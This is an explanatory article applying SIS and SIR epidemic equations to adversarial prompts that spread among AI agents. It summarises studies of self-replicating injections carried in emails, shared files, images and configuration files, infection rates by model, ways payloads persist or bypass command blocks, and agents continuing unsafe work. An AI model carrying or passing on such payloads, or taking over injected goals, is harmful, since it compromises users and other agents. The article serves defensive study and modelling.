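# Epidemic models of adversarial prompts spreading among AI agents

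## Epidemic models and what they assume

An epidemic model of adversarial prompts uses equations from the study of infectious disease to describe how many AI agents in a population hold a harmful instruction at a given time, when the agents pass that instruction to one another. The model predicts whether an outbreak dies out or persists from only a few inputs: how often agents read each other's output, how often that infects the reader, and how long an infected agent stays infected.

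An agent here is a language model that acts through tools and messages instead of only answering a user. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result in a loop, with added modules for planning, memory and tool use. Memory matters because an agent that saves its mail may read a bad message again when it searches that mail a week later. A chatbot without memory loses the message when the conversation ends.

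Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) describes this as an attack in which a hacker slips a model instructions to do things that its developers or users do not want. The instructions can sit in a web page, a piece of code or an email. The adversarial text or image is the payload, and some payloads also get the agent to pass them on. An agent that holds such a payload and can pass it on is a carrier, whether or not it does anything else harmful.

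Researchers demonstrated an adversarial prompt spreading between email assistants in 2024. Schneier on Security (2024) quotes their description, in which an adversarial email enters an assistant's database, the assistant retrieves it while answering a query, and the assistant's reply carries the infection into the next client's database.

OpenAI gave a more recent reason to model the problem on 25 September 2026, when it published a post titled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". Its attacker model, GPT-Red, discovered the injections. OpenAI says GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes how GPT models respond and tries again. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 27 June GPT-Red found injections that made agents copy them into outgoing emails, files and code comments. In the simplest example, an agent answering an email appended the whole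 original message, including the injection, to its reply.

However, the researchers had given the attacker the added goal of making the target model repeat the injection on a public output channel, according to OpenAI's post, which CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) quotes in Chinese. The result therefore shows that an attacker who seeks self-copying can get it from models of the GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 generation, but not how often self-copying payloads appear otherwise. The tool calls were also simulated, and Cross notes that the published examples show one agent reproducing the injection but no second agent picking it up. The examples therefore can't be used to estimate a rate of spread.

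What happens with many agents is a separate question, and Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, make the case for treating it as an epidemic. Their point is that an agent may rarely start on a forbidden course of action and still readily continue one that reaches it as work in progress. Across the four model set-ups they tested, agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases after the researchers inserted an unsafe work history. If that pattern holds generally, testing agents one at a time in clean conditions will badly understate the risk to a connected population. (They measured how recipients respond to exposure. They did not produce a self-sustaining outbreak, and they are clear about that.)

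### Where the equations come from

W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick published the founding model in 1927 and compared it with plague deaths in Bombay. Their main result was that an epidemic can start only if the density of susceptible people exceeds a threshold, and that it ends before infecting all of them. Their full equations let infectiousness and recovery vary with the time since infection. Most textbooks present the special case in which these rates are constant.

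Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the approach to computers in papers from 1991 and 1993. Xu, Lu and Xu (2012) credit them with starting the study of computer virus dynamics in *Push- and Pull-based Epidemic Spreading in Networks*. In Kephart and White's model, a cleaned machine could catch the same virus again, which was realistic for people swapping disks. They found the same kind of threshold. If machines are cleaned faster than the virus reaches new ones, the virus dies out, and otherwise it can persist at a steady level. The first epidemic model of AI agents, in the 2024 Agent Smith study, reuses this approach for agents that chat in random pairs.

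### The SIS model

In an SIS model (susceptible–infected–susceptible) a recovered agent can catch the payload again. Let $s$ be the share of agents that are susceptible and $i$ the share that are carriers, so that $s + i = 1$. Time runs in rounds. In each round an agent reads on average $c$ pieces of output from other agents, and each such reading counts as one contact. The infection probability $\beta$ is the chance that one contact with a carrier infects a susceptible agent. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is the chance per round that a carrier loses the payload. Then

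$$\frac{di}{dt} = c\beta\, s\, i - \gamma\, i$$

The first term counts new infections. A susceptible agent has $c$ contacts in a round, and a share $i$ of them are with carriers. Each contact with a carrier infects the agent with probability $\beta$, so its risk per round is about $c\beta i$. Multiplying this risk by $s$ gives the new infections as a share of the whole population. The second term subtracts the carriers that recover.

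(A warning for anyone comparing papers: many write $\beta$ for the whole product $c\beta$. That quantity is a rate of infections per unit of time, and it can exceed 1. Here $\beta$ is always a probability.)

The basic reproduction number $R_0$ is the average number of agents that one carrier infects when all the others are susceptible. A carrier keeps the payload for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average, has $c$ contacts in each and infects a fraction $\beta$ of them, so

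$$R_0 = \frac{c\beta}{\gamma}$$

With one contact per round, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, a carrier lasts ten rounds, has ten contacts and infects two agents.

This formula is enough to check some claims in the literature. Wang and Saxena calculate from published injection rates that one compromised agent could start an outbreak through a channel that ten agents read, even if those agents run on the frontier model that best resisted indirect injection in one benchmark. With ten readers, any infection probability above 10% gives $R_0 > 1$, so the claim is plausible. But it requires each hijacked reader to post the payload to ten more readers. Injection rates usually count agents that obey the injected text, and some of those will not pass it on, so the true $R_0$ could well be lower.

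Substituting $R_0$ into the equation gives

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \gamma\, i\,(R_0 s - 1)$$

and the behaviour of the model follows from the bracket. The product $R_0 s$ is the reproduction number $R$ at that moment, since only a share $s$ of a carrier's contacts are still susceptible. When the first carrier appears, $s$ is close to 1. The outbreak therefore grows if $R_0 > 1$ and shrinks if $R_0 < 1$, and the condition $R_0 = 1$ is the epidemic threshold.

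Below the threshold of $R_0 = 1$, an adversarial prompt can still spread before it dies out. One carrier infects $R_0$ others on average, those infect $R_0^2$, and so on, for an expected total of $1/(1-R_0)$ agents including the first, or ten when $R_0 = 0.9$.

Above the threshold, growth stops when the right-hand side reaches zero. Either $i = 0$, which means that there is no outbreak, or $R_0 s = 1$. In the second case $s = 1/R_0$, and since $i = 1 - s$,

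$$i^* = 1 - \frac{1}{R_0}$$

This is the endemic level, the steady infected share at which an SIS outbreak settles. For $R_0 = 2$ it is 50%, because once half of all agents are carriers, half of each carrier's contacts already have the payload. Each carrier then infects one other agent on average instead of two, which is just enough to replace itself. If chance pushes the infected share above 50%, $R$ drops below 1 and the share falls back.

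$R_0$ determines the endemic level but not how fast the outbreak reaches it. At the rates in the example, the infected share at first grows by about 10% a round, doubling roughly every seven rounds. Starting from one carrier among 1,000 agents, the outbreak takes about 62 rounds to reach 250. Dividing both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by ten leaves $R_0$ at 2 and the endemic level at 50%, but reaching 250 agents then takes about 620 rounds.

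### The SIR model

In an SIR model (susceptible–infected–recovered) agents that recover stay immune. They form a third group with share $r$:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = -c\beta\, s\, i, \qquad \frac{di}{dt} = c\beta\, s\, i - \gamma\, i, \qquad \frac{dr}{dt} = \gamma\, i$$

The equation for carriers, $R_0$ and the threshold are the same as before, but recovered agents no longer return to the susceptible pool. That pool can only shrink, so every outbreak ends. The infected share peaks when $s$ has fallen to $1/R_0$ and then declines to zero. Because there is no endemic level, the useful quantity is the final size $z$, the share of agents that catch the payload at some point.

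To find it, divide the first equation by the third. The infected share cancels and leaves $ds/dr = -R_0 s$, which has the solution $s = e^{-R_0 r}$ if nearly everyone was susceptible at the start. When the outbreak is over there are no carriers left, so $r = z$ and $s = 1 - z$:

$$1 - z = e^{-R_0 z}$$

Repeated substitution gives a numerical value for $z$, which has no elementary formula. For $R_0 = 2$, a guess of $z = 0.8$ gives $1 - e^{-1.6} = 0.798$, and a few more substitutions converge to 0.797, so about 80% of agents catch the payload.

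The outbreak eventually infects 80% of the agents, even though the number of carriers stops growing when half the agents are still susceptible. At that point about 15% of the agents are carriers, and they keep infecting others while their number falls.

The 50% and the 80% measure different things, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the SIR outbreak is the worse one. The SIS figure is the share infected at any one moment, indefinitely, and over time practically every agent gets infected, many of them repeatedly. The SIR outbreak never has more than about 15% of agents infected at once. Here are both models at other values of $R_0$, calculated from the formulas above:

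| $R_0$ | SIS: endemic level | SIR: infected at the peak | SIR: final size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 9% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 48% | 99% |

The endemic level and the final size rise most steeply just above the threshold, then flatten. The SIR peak rises slowly at first (it is only 0.4% at $R_0 = 1.1$) and fastest at an $R_0$ of about 1.65. A defence that lowers $R_0$ from 5 to 3 barely changes the SIR final size, but lowering it from 1.5 to 1.1 cuts the final size by more than two thirds.

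The choice of epidemic model for AI agents depends on whether recovery makes them immune. Clearing an agent's context removes the payload but leaves the agent as easy to infect as before, which suggests an SIS model. Wu and colleagues also do not assume lasting immunity after recovery. If recovery includes a patch or filter that blocks the same payload next time, an SIR model fits better.

### The six assumptions

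Both models rest on the same simplifications, and for AI agents several of them are doubtful.

- Even mixing. The product $s\,i$ appears in the equations only because every agent is equally likely to meet every other. *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* describes the assumption in the standard models as equal contact among all individuals, with an infection rate that depends on the density of the infected population. An email assistant, by contrast, mostly writes to the same few people, and a shared file can reach a whole team at once.
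- Constant rates. $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the same in round 500 as in round 1, and a carrier that has held the payload for a long time is exactly as likely to lose it in the next round as one that has just caught it. This is the restriction that Kermack and McKendrick's full model did not have. Agents with saved memory strain it, because one that clears its context may fetch the payload back from its own database.
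- Identical agents. One value of $\beta$ and one of $\gamma$ cover everybody. Real populations mix models, tools and permissions, and an average infection probability of 20% could mean that every agent is somewhat vulnerable or that one in five always gives in.
- Independent contacts. With $\beta = 0.2$, five contacts with carriers infect an agent with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, as if each reading were a new toss of a coin. Copies of one language model reading the same text are probably not like that. A payload that fails on the first reading is likely to fail on the second, and one that works on one copy is likely to work on the rest.
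- An unchanging infectious agent, which in this case means an unchanging payload. OpenAI's email example fits well, since the agent quoted the original message in full. An agent that summarises or translates what it reads will pass on something else, and the new version may have a different $\beta$.
- A large population. The equations treat shares as smooth quantities and leave out luck, which matters most when there are few carriers. Under constant rates, a chain that starts from a single carrier dies out by chance with probability $1/R_0$, so at $R_0 = 2$ half of all introductions come to nothing even though the equations predict an outbreak every time. Once there are dozens of carriers, chance extinction becomes very unlikely. Agent populations of a suitable size do exist: the unauthorised message board in the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion had roughly 1,200 participating agents, according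 to the investigation that Wu and colleagues cite. A team of five agents working on one codebase is another matter, and there the smooth curves are a poor guide.

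## Deciding what counts as infected, recovered and a contact

An SIS or SIR model needs a rule that assigns every agent to a group, and researchers have used quite different rules. The infected group matters most because new infections and recoveries both depend on its size.

In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), researchers simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant that has its own private memory. The assistants never message each other. They read and write files that their users exchange, and one of those files carries a payload at the start. A language model acting as judge then inspects what each assistant has stored. An assistant is goal-infected if its memory keeps the attacker's goal, which can be as harmless as a preference for Coca-Cola or as serious as running the attacker's software. It is fully infected if it also keeps enough of the instructions for spreading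 that goal. The researchers ran the test with a mix of goals and again with only security-critical ones, such as muting alerts or leaking data:

| Model | Mixed goals: goal-infected | Mixed goals: fully infected | Security-critical: goal-infected | Security-critical: fully infected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 27% | 22% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 32% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 83% | 80% |
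| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 91% | 89% |

The infected state should count only full infections, because the term $c\beta\, s\, i$ multiplies the susceptible share by the share of agents that can infect them. An assistant that remembers the attacker's goal but has lost the instructions for spreading it contributes little to that term. Estimating the damage also requires the number of goal infections, meaning all assistants that now hold the attacker's goal.

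For DeepSeek-V4-Pro the difference is large enough to reverse a conclusion. Suppose a modeller took the mixed-goal shares for endemic levels of an SIS outbreak and worked back through $i^* = 1 - 1/R_0$. The 98% would give $R_0 = 50$ and the 71% would give about 3.4. A defence that blocked 80% of transmissions would then leave $R_0$ at 10 in one case and push it below 0.7 in the other. (Neither value is a real estimate. The runs were short and the assistants did not lose the payload, so there was no equilibrium to measure.)

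No fixed factor converts one count into the other. With security-critical goals, the gap for DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrank from 27 points to 2, and the two counts were identical in 10 of 12 larger runs with 30 assistants. According to the paper, every measure was equal or lower for security-critical goals, but in its own figures full infection rose for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B while goal infection fell. The researchers ran each security-critical scenario only once, so some of this may be noise, but in these figures, whether dangerous goals spread better or worse than ordinary ones depends on which count is used.

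Full infection isn't a perfect measure either, because the judge reads stored text and doesn't observe whether the assistant infects others. An assistant that has lost the instructions may still mention the goal in a file, and another assistant that reads the file may pick up the goal. The paper's figures for how many hops a chain survives use goal infection, so they could overstate how far the self-spreading form travelled.

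### Carriers without symptoms

The opposite error is to leave out agents that spread the payload but do nothing else wrong. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked agents on OpenClaw, an open-source platform whose agents load a set of configuration files at the start of every session. They count an agent as infected only if it writes the payload into its configuration, runs the attacker's command after a restart, and passes the payload on. To check the last condition, they sent the agent a routine message in a fresh channel and looked for the payload in its reply.

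They then blocked the agents from running commands outside a short approved list, or from running any at all. Harmful execution fell from 0.71 of trials to zero, but propagation only fell from 0.76 to 0.70, a drop that could be due to chance if the second figure comes from about 180 trials. Persistence also barely changed (0.79 to 0.75). The block didn't stop the spread because OpenClaw agents edit files with a different tool from the one that runs commands.

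Under the three-part definition, the infection rate is zero when commands are blocked. Zhang and colleagues describe this zero as misleading because agents can still pass the prompt on, and they call such agents "asymptomatic carriers". Their projection multiplies the overall success rate by five peers per cycle, which would give no new infections with commands blocked. Multiplying the propagation rate by five instead gives 3.5 new carriers per existing carrier each cycle.

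Even without the block, Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models, passed the payload on in 55% of trials but met all three conditions for infection in only 40%. So in 15% of trials, the agent spread the payload but did not count as infected.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem in *Agent Smith* by using two variables. Their agents chat in pairs about images, and one agent starts with an adversarial image in its album. The first variable is the share of agents that carry the image. The second is the share that also behave harmfully in a given round, which equals the first times a constant symptom probability. The equation for spread tracks the share of carriers. However, *Agent Smith* uses "infected" only for carriers with symptoms, so using its "infection ratio" as $i$ puts the wrong number into the formulas unless every carrier has symptoms.

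A related problem is that researchers often can't see which agents carry the payload and have to infer it from output. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, use the same paired chats to test a cure. They count an answering agent as infected if it gives the attacker's chosen harmful answer, and a questioning agent as infected if it gets that answer after bringing up the adversarial image. In each round, the count usually misses a carrier that answers a healthy questioner and includes a healthy agent that answers a carrier. With random pairing these two errors are about equally common and cancel, so the total is a fair guide to the number of carriers whose image is active, but a poor guide to who infected whom.

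### Sessions, exposure and recovery

The most explicit set of states comes from Wu and colleagues at Tencent Zhuque Lab, whose paper is about agents that go wrong without an attacker. An agent might, for instance, try to obtain restricted answers instead of solving its task, and other agents might then take up the plan. Their unit is one agent in one active session, so a single language model can be infected in one conversation and susceptible in another. The states are:

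- Susceptible: the session has a clean context.
- Exposed: the session has received a fragment of unsafe work but has not yet produced or carried out a harmful continuation.
- Infected: the context has gone rogue, and the session can act on it and send further fragments to others.
- Recovered: the session is back to normal, or someone has contained it by quarantine or reset.

A session can also go directly from susceptible to infected without any contact, which is how the outbreaks begin. In a model of an attack, the planted payload causes this initial infection.

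They offer the states as a framework and don't fit them to an outbreak, since estimating contact rates, recovery rates and $R_0$ would need experiments on whole populations. They also warn against counting an agent as recovered just because it did no harm. When deepseek-v4-flash received only part of an unsafe work history, it did no harm in any of 60 episodes, but it never completed the task safely either. It timed out in 22 episodes and left the other 38 unresolved.

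The session is a sensible unit to count when the payload is in the conversation. AgentWorm's payload is stored in a configuration file, and it was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials where this was checked. Every new session of such an agent starts out infected, so the unit has to be the agent together with its files. If sessions were the unit, one infected agent would be counted dozens of times, and each closed session would be recorded as a recovery.

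"Exposed" also means different things in different models. *Agent-based Monte Carlo simulations for reaction-diffusion models, population dynamics, and epidemic spreading* (2025) recommends the SEIR model when incubation times matter. In that model, an exposed individual has caught the disease but is not yet infectious. In the Tencent scheme, an exposed session may still reject what it received. Putting the Tencent count into standard SEIR equations would therefore treat every agent that saw the payload as infected, including any that reject it.

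Agents with memory can have a true incubation period between storing a payload and retrieving it. If every exposed agent eventually becomes a carrier, the delay slows the outbreak but doesn't change $R_0$. With one contact per round, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, an average incubation of ten rounds cuts early growth from about 10% a round to about 4%.

### Choosing between SIS and SIR

A reset alone leaves an agent as easy to infect as before, so SIS is the default model for agents. SIR is appropriate only if there is a reason the same payload would fail the second time.

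Wang and Saxena argue that there is no reason to count a cleaned agent as recovered. Self-spreading prompts exploit instruction following, the feature that makes agents useful, so in their view no patch removes the vulnerability. That seems right about the language model but too strong about the agent as a whole. Zhang and colleagues confined all tools to an isolated container, which discarded edits to the configuration at the end of the session. Persistence and propagation both fell to zero for all four models they tested, even though the models were as easy to persuade as before. An operator who cleans an agent and restarts it in such a container therefore has good grounds for counting it as recovered, at least for payloads that depend on the configuration file.

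A warning in the agent's instructions is weaker. The strictest wording that Zhang and colleagues found in public templates tells agents never to change their own files when outsiders ask. It reduced the attack's overall success rate from 65% to 37%. An agent that keeps such a warning after recovery is harder to infect but far from immune, so it fits better in a second susceptible group with a lower $\beta$.

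A quarantined agent can be counted as recovered while the quarantine lasts. Epidemiologists also read the R as "removed", the term used in *A Quantum-Compliant Formulation for Network Epidemic Control* (2025), and a quarantined agent is removed from contact even if it still holds the payload. The Tencent scheme puts quarantined, reset and self-corrected sessions in one group. This is fine for describing an incident but awkward in an equation, because these sessions face quite different risks afterwards.

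Immunity can also be temporary. In the *Cowpox* simulations, a cured agent is protected only until the cure image leaves its album, and a carrier may reinfect it even before then. The usual model for temporary immunity is SIRS, in which recovered agents become susceptible again over time. If the protection is very short, SIRS becomes the SIS model.

Infected agents sometimes don't recover on their own. *Share-Borne AI Virus* followed 1,473 infected assistants for up to 15 time steps and found no measurable loss of the goal or the spreading instructions. If no one cleans such agents, the recovery rate $\gamma$ is close to zero, the recovered state is empty, and the infected share can only rise. Any higher recovery rate in a model of these agents is therefore an assumption about how quickly their operators clean them.

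*When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) applies an SIR model to extremist narratives, with default values of $\beta = 0.45$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Recovered agents can't catch the narrative again, but this is an assumption of the simulation, not a finding about agents. The simulation also assumes that the extremist agents that start the spread never recover, which has a larger effect. Because the infected group never empties, the usual result that an outbreak dies out when $R_0$ is below 1 no longer holds.

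Fitting both models to data from early in an outbreak won't show which is better, because their curves only separate once many agents have recovered. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) reports fits of both models to the spread of alarm in a simulated evacuation, which involved no adversarial prompts. An SIS model followed the pooled curve with a typical error of about 8 percentage points, but neither model matched both phases of the outbreak with one pair of rates. When each run was fitted separately, the transmission and recovery rates were poorly determined, but their ratio was fairly stable. A good fit may therefore give a reliable estimate of $R_0$ but a poor estimate of how long agents stay infected.

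A more informative, direct test would infect a set of agents, clean them exactly as an operator would, expose them again, and compare the infection probabilities for the first and second exposures. Equal probabilities support SIS, and a second probability near zero supports SIR. A second probability between these values calls for a model with partial or temporary immunity.

### Contacts and time steps

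The infection probability is a chance per contact, so it has no meaning until a contact is defined. Studies that report something like $\beta$ define a contact very differently. *Mind Viruses* (2026), for example, studies ideas that spread between agents. One contact in that study is a whole episode in which an infected agent interacts with a fresh one for several turns and a language model then judges whether the idea took hold.

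| Study | One contact | Time step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gu and colleagues | A chat in which a carrier asks and another agent answers | A round, with one chat per agent |
| Zhang and colleagues | A trial of up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns | An "interaction cycle" with five peers |
| *Share-Borne AI Virus* | An uninfected assistant reads a file | A scheduled step in which roughly 16–40% of users act |
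| *Mind Viruses* | An episode of several turns | None, results are per hop |
| *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* | One infected neighbour during one step | A simulation step |

The definition of a contact alone can change $\beta$ by a factor of ten. In AgentWorm, DeepSeek-V3.2 was infected in 78% of trials, which lasted up to 24 turns. If every trial ran for 24 turns and each turn carried the same independent chance of infection, that chance would be about 6%. A modeller who counts each message as a contact but uses 0.78 will predict an outbreak that is far too fast.

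Even this conversion is unreliable, because it assumes that attempts are independent. Attacks on GLM-5 succeeded on the first attempt in 48% of trials. If attempts were independent, 86% of trials would succeed within three attempts, but only 56% did. It is therefore safer to measure $\beta$ using the epidemic model's definition of a contact than to calculate it from a rate measured under a different definition.

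File reading raises a further question, since the payload passes from a carrier to a file and from the file to a reader. *Share-Borne AI Virus* separates the chance that a read lands on an infected file (the encounter) from the chance that the reader then takes up the goal (the conversion). For GPT-5.6 Luna, conversion is 0.69. That is $\beta$ if a contact means reading an infected file. If a contact means reading any file written by a carrier, $\beta$ has to include the chance that the carrier wrote the goal into it. For Luna this appears to be only around 0.4, which brings $\beta$ down to about 0.3. The encounter rate should stay out of $\beta$ altogether. It rises as more files become infected, and the equation already accounts for that through $i$. (All of these figures refer to goal infection, so the values for true carriers may be lower.)

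Whether a chat counts as a contact also depends on its direction. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, every agent has one chat per round, but only the answering agent can catch the image, and an agent answers in half of its chats. In the notation used here, $c$ is therefore one half. Setting it to 1 would double $R_0$.

The values of $c$ and $\gamma$ depend on the time step. A 5% chance of recovery per cycle, the baseline in AgentWorm, means much faster recovery if a cycle lasts an hour than if it lasts a week. As long as both rates use the same step, its length cancels in $R_0 = c\beta/\gamma$, so reproduction numbers from different studies are easier to compare than their values of $\beta$. A study like *Mind Viruses* that measures infection per hop can show whether a payload stays infectious along a chain, but not how fast it spreads.

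A long time step can also push the calculated infection probability above 1. With five contacts per cycle, $\beta = 0.84$ and half the population infected, the term $c\beta i$ gives each susceptible agent a probability of 2.1 per cycle. The chance of at least one infection in five independent contacts is $1 - (1 - 0.42)^5$, or 93%. Using that formula or a shorter step avoids the problem.

Readers cannot infer these definitions from a model's symbols. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) uses $\beta$ for a probability per message or per access to shared memory and $\gamma$ for the rate at which recovered agents lose their resistance, so $\beta/\gamma$ is not a reproduction number in that paper.

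### A checklist for modellers

Anyone publishing an epidemic model of agents should answer the questions below. The answers given are for the simulation by Gu and colleagues.

- What is one member of the population? One agent with its own chat history and image album. The agents all run on the same language model, so the model itself can't be the unit.
- What makes a member infected, and how does anyone check? For the spread equation, it carries the adversarial image. Harmful behaviour is a separate variable.
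- Is there an exposed state? No. An agent that receives the image in one round can pass it on in the next.
- What ends an infection? Newer images push the adversarial one out of an album of fixed length.
- What happens on a second exposure? The agent catches the image with the same probability as before, which makes this an SIS model.
- What is one contact, and which way does the payload travel? One chat, from the questioner to the answerer.
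- How many contacts does an agent have per time step, and how long is the step? One chat per round, half of them as the answerer. A round has no fixed length in hours.
- Do infections arrive from anywhere else? The attacker plants one image at the start and does nothing afterwards.
- Which numbers are constants, and is that realistic? Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constant in the equation, although Gu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice they may change from round to round.

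## Deriving the threshold for agents that chat in random pairs

*Agent Smith* uses an SIS model for agents that chat in random pairs. Gu and colleagues derive it from the rules of a single chat, so readers can see where each term comes from and where the approximations enter.

### One round of chat

The population has $N$ agents, with $N$ even. Each round starts by randomly splitting them into $N/2$ questioners and $N/2$ answerers and pairing each questioner with one answerer. The questioner picks an image from its album and sends it with a question. The answerer replies and keeps a copy of the image, while the questioner's album doesn't change. An adversarial image can therefore spread only from questioner to answerer. Gu and colleagues chose this one-way rule to make the attack harder.

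Three constants describe the payload:

- $\beta$ is the chance that a questioner carrying the image infects an answerer that doesn't have it.
- $\gamma$ is the chance per round that a carrier loses the image.
- $\alpha$, the symptom probability, is the chance that a carrier behaves harmfully in a given round.

Let $c_t$ be the share of agents that carry the image at the start of round $t$. (The general SIS equation used $i$ for the carriers and $c$ for contacts per round.)

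Now look at one pair. The questioner is a carrier with probability $c_t$ and the answerer is susceptible with probability $1 - c_t$, so the chance of a carrier questioning a susceptible agent is $c_t(1 - c_t)$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives the chance that this chat creates a new carrier. With $N/2$ chats in a round, the expected number of new carriers is $\frac{N}{2}\beta c_t(1-c_t)$, and dividing by $N$ turns that into a share of the population. Over the same round a fraction $\gamma$ of the existing carriers lose the image. Putting the two together:

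$$c_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,c_t + \frac{\beta\, c_t(1-c_t)}{2}$$

The factor of 2 appears because only half of the agents answer in any one round, and only answerers can catch the image. A single carrier asks in half of all rounds and infects its partner with probability $\beta$, so it creates $\beta/2$ new carriers per round on average, matching the formula. The partner's role adds no second factor of one half, because a questioner's partner always answers.

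If the image could pass in both directions, a chat would be risky whenever exactly one agent was a carrier. That happens with probability $2c_t(1-c_t)$, and the 2s would cancel. The one-way rule therefore halves the reproduction number.

### From the recurrence to a curve

The recurrence produces the carrier share one round at a time, but it has no simple formula for $c_t$. To get one, Gu and colleagues treat time as continuous and replace the change over one round, $c_{t+1} - c_t$, with a rate of change:

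$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta\, c\,(1-c)}{2} - \gamma\, c$$

Two abbreviations make this easier to solve. Let $g = \beta/2 - \gamma$, which is the growth rate when carriers are rare, and let $c^* = 1 - 2\gamma/\beta$. The equation becomes $dc/dt = gc - \beta c^2/2$. The squared term is the obstacle, and working with $u = 1/c$ removes it:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\frac{1}{c^2}\,\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{2} - g\,u$$

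This is a linear equation. The right-hand side is zero at $u = \beta/(2g)$, which equals $1/c^*$, and the distance from that point changes by a factor of $e^{-gt}$ over $t$ rounds. So

$$\frac{1}{c_t} = \frac{1}{c^*} + \left(\frac{1}{c_0} - \frac{1}{c^*}\right)e^{-gt}$$

and turning both sides upside down gives

$$c_t = \frac{c^*}{1 + \left(\dfrac{c^*}{c_0} - 1\right)e^{-gt}}$$

Gu and colleagues write the same solution in terms of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. If the initial share is low, the solution is an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first, then slows and levels off at $c^*$.

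### The threshold and the endemic level

What happens in the long run depends on the sign of $g$. If $\beta > 2\gamma$, then $g$ is positive, $e^{-gt}$ shrinks to zero, and the carrier share approaches

$$c^* = 1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta}$$

from any starting share above zero. An outbreak that starts above this level falls to it. If $\beta < 2\gamma$, the carriers disappear exponentially fast.

Gu and colleagues state the threshold as $\beta = 2\gamma$ and don't use a reproduction number, but it is easy to supply one. Each agent answers in half of all rounds, which makes half a contact per round, so the general formula gives

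$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{2\gamma}$$

The threshold $\beta = 2\gamma$ is then the usual $R_0 = 1$, and the endemic level is the usual $1 - 1/R_0$.

Exactly on the threshold the closed solution above breaks down, because $g$ and $c^*$ are both zero. In that case $du/dt = \beta/2$, so $u$ grows in a straight line and

$$c_t = \frac{2c_0}{2 + c_0\,\beta\, t}$$

This goes to zero, but very slowly. With $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, a population that starts with only carriers is still 9% carriers after 100 rounds.

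That matters for Gu and colleagues' guideline that a defence provably works if it achieves $\beta \le 2\gamma$, because the guarantee concerns the limit of infinite time. Suppose a defence cuts $\beta$ from 0.8 to 0.18 while $\gamma$ stays at 0.1. It meets the guideline, with $R_0 = 0.9$, but would take about 235 rounds to bring the carriers down from 75% to 1%.

### A worked example, with symptoms

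To plot their theoretical curves, Gu and colleagues use default values of $\beta = 0.8$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.95$. With these values, a carrier on average keeps the image for ten rounds, asks the questions in five of them and infects four agents, so $R_0 = 4$. The share of agents carrying the image settles at $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 75\%$.

The share of agents that carry the image and also behave harmfully is $p_t = \alpha c_t$, which settles at $0.95 \times 75\%$, or about 71%. Since $\alpha$ appears nowhere in the equation for $c_t$, it has no effect on the threshold or on the speed of the outbreak. With $\alpha = 0.1$ there would be just as many carriers, but only 7.5% of agents would misbehave in any given round. (Putting the 71% into $R_0 = 1/(1 - c^*)$ would give about 3.5 instead of 4.)

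Something close to this happened in the paper's simulations. In three failed attacks with a weaker image, $\beta$ stayed high while $\alpha$ dropped, so the image kept spreading among agents that mostly didn't produce the exact harmful output.

The default values conflict with how the rates are measured. The model treats carrying the image and showing symptoms as independent, but in Gu and colleagues' simulation both rates depend on whether a carrier retrieves the image. They take $\beta$ to be the fraction of carriers that retrieve the image when asked to pick one, and $\alpha$ to be that fraction multiplied by the chance that the retrieved image triggers the harmful output, so $\alpha$ can't exceed $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.8$, the symptom probability would be at most about 0.8, and the visibly infected share at most about 60%. The 71% illustrates the algebra, but a real system with $\beta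 = 0.8$ wouldn't reach it on these definitions.

### How long the outbreak takes

To find the time at which carriers reach a chosen share $c_T$, solve the closed solution for $t$. If the outbreak starts from one agent, so that $c_0 = 1/N$ with $N$ large, the answer is

$$T \approx \frac{1}{g}\left[\ln N + \ln\frac{c_T\, c^*}{c^* - c_T}\right]$$

The default values give $g = 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.3$. With a million agents and a target of half the population, the first logarithm is 13.8 and the second is $\ln 1.5$, or 0.4. Dividing their sum by 0.3 gives about 47 rounds.

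Nearly all of this time comes from $\ln N$. By the same formula, the first 1,000 carriers take 23 rounds to appear, so fewer than one agent in a thousand has the image for about half of the 47 rounds. Going from 50% to 70% of agents takes only six or seven more rounds. But the second logarithm grows without limit as $c_T$ approaches $c^*$, because the outbreak approaches the endemic level without ever reaching it.

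Because the time to reach half the agents grows with $\ln N$, a larger population offers little protection. Starting from one carrier, the prompt reaches half the agents in about 24 rounds when there are a thousand, 47 when there are a million, and 70 when there are a billion. Each thousandfold increase adds 23 rounds. An attacker who had to compromise agents one per round would need at least a million rounds for a million agents.

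The formula depends on population size only through the starting share of carriers. To save computing time, the paper's largest simulation started with the image in 1,024 of about a million agents, so its predicted curve is the same as for a single carrier among 1,024.

### What continuous time costs

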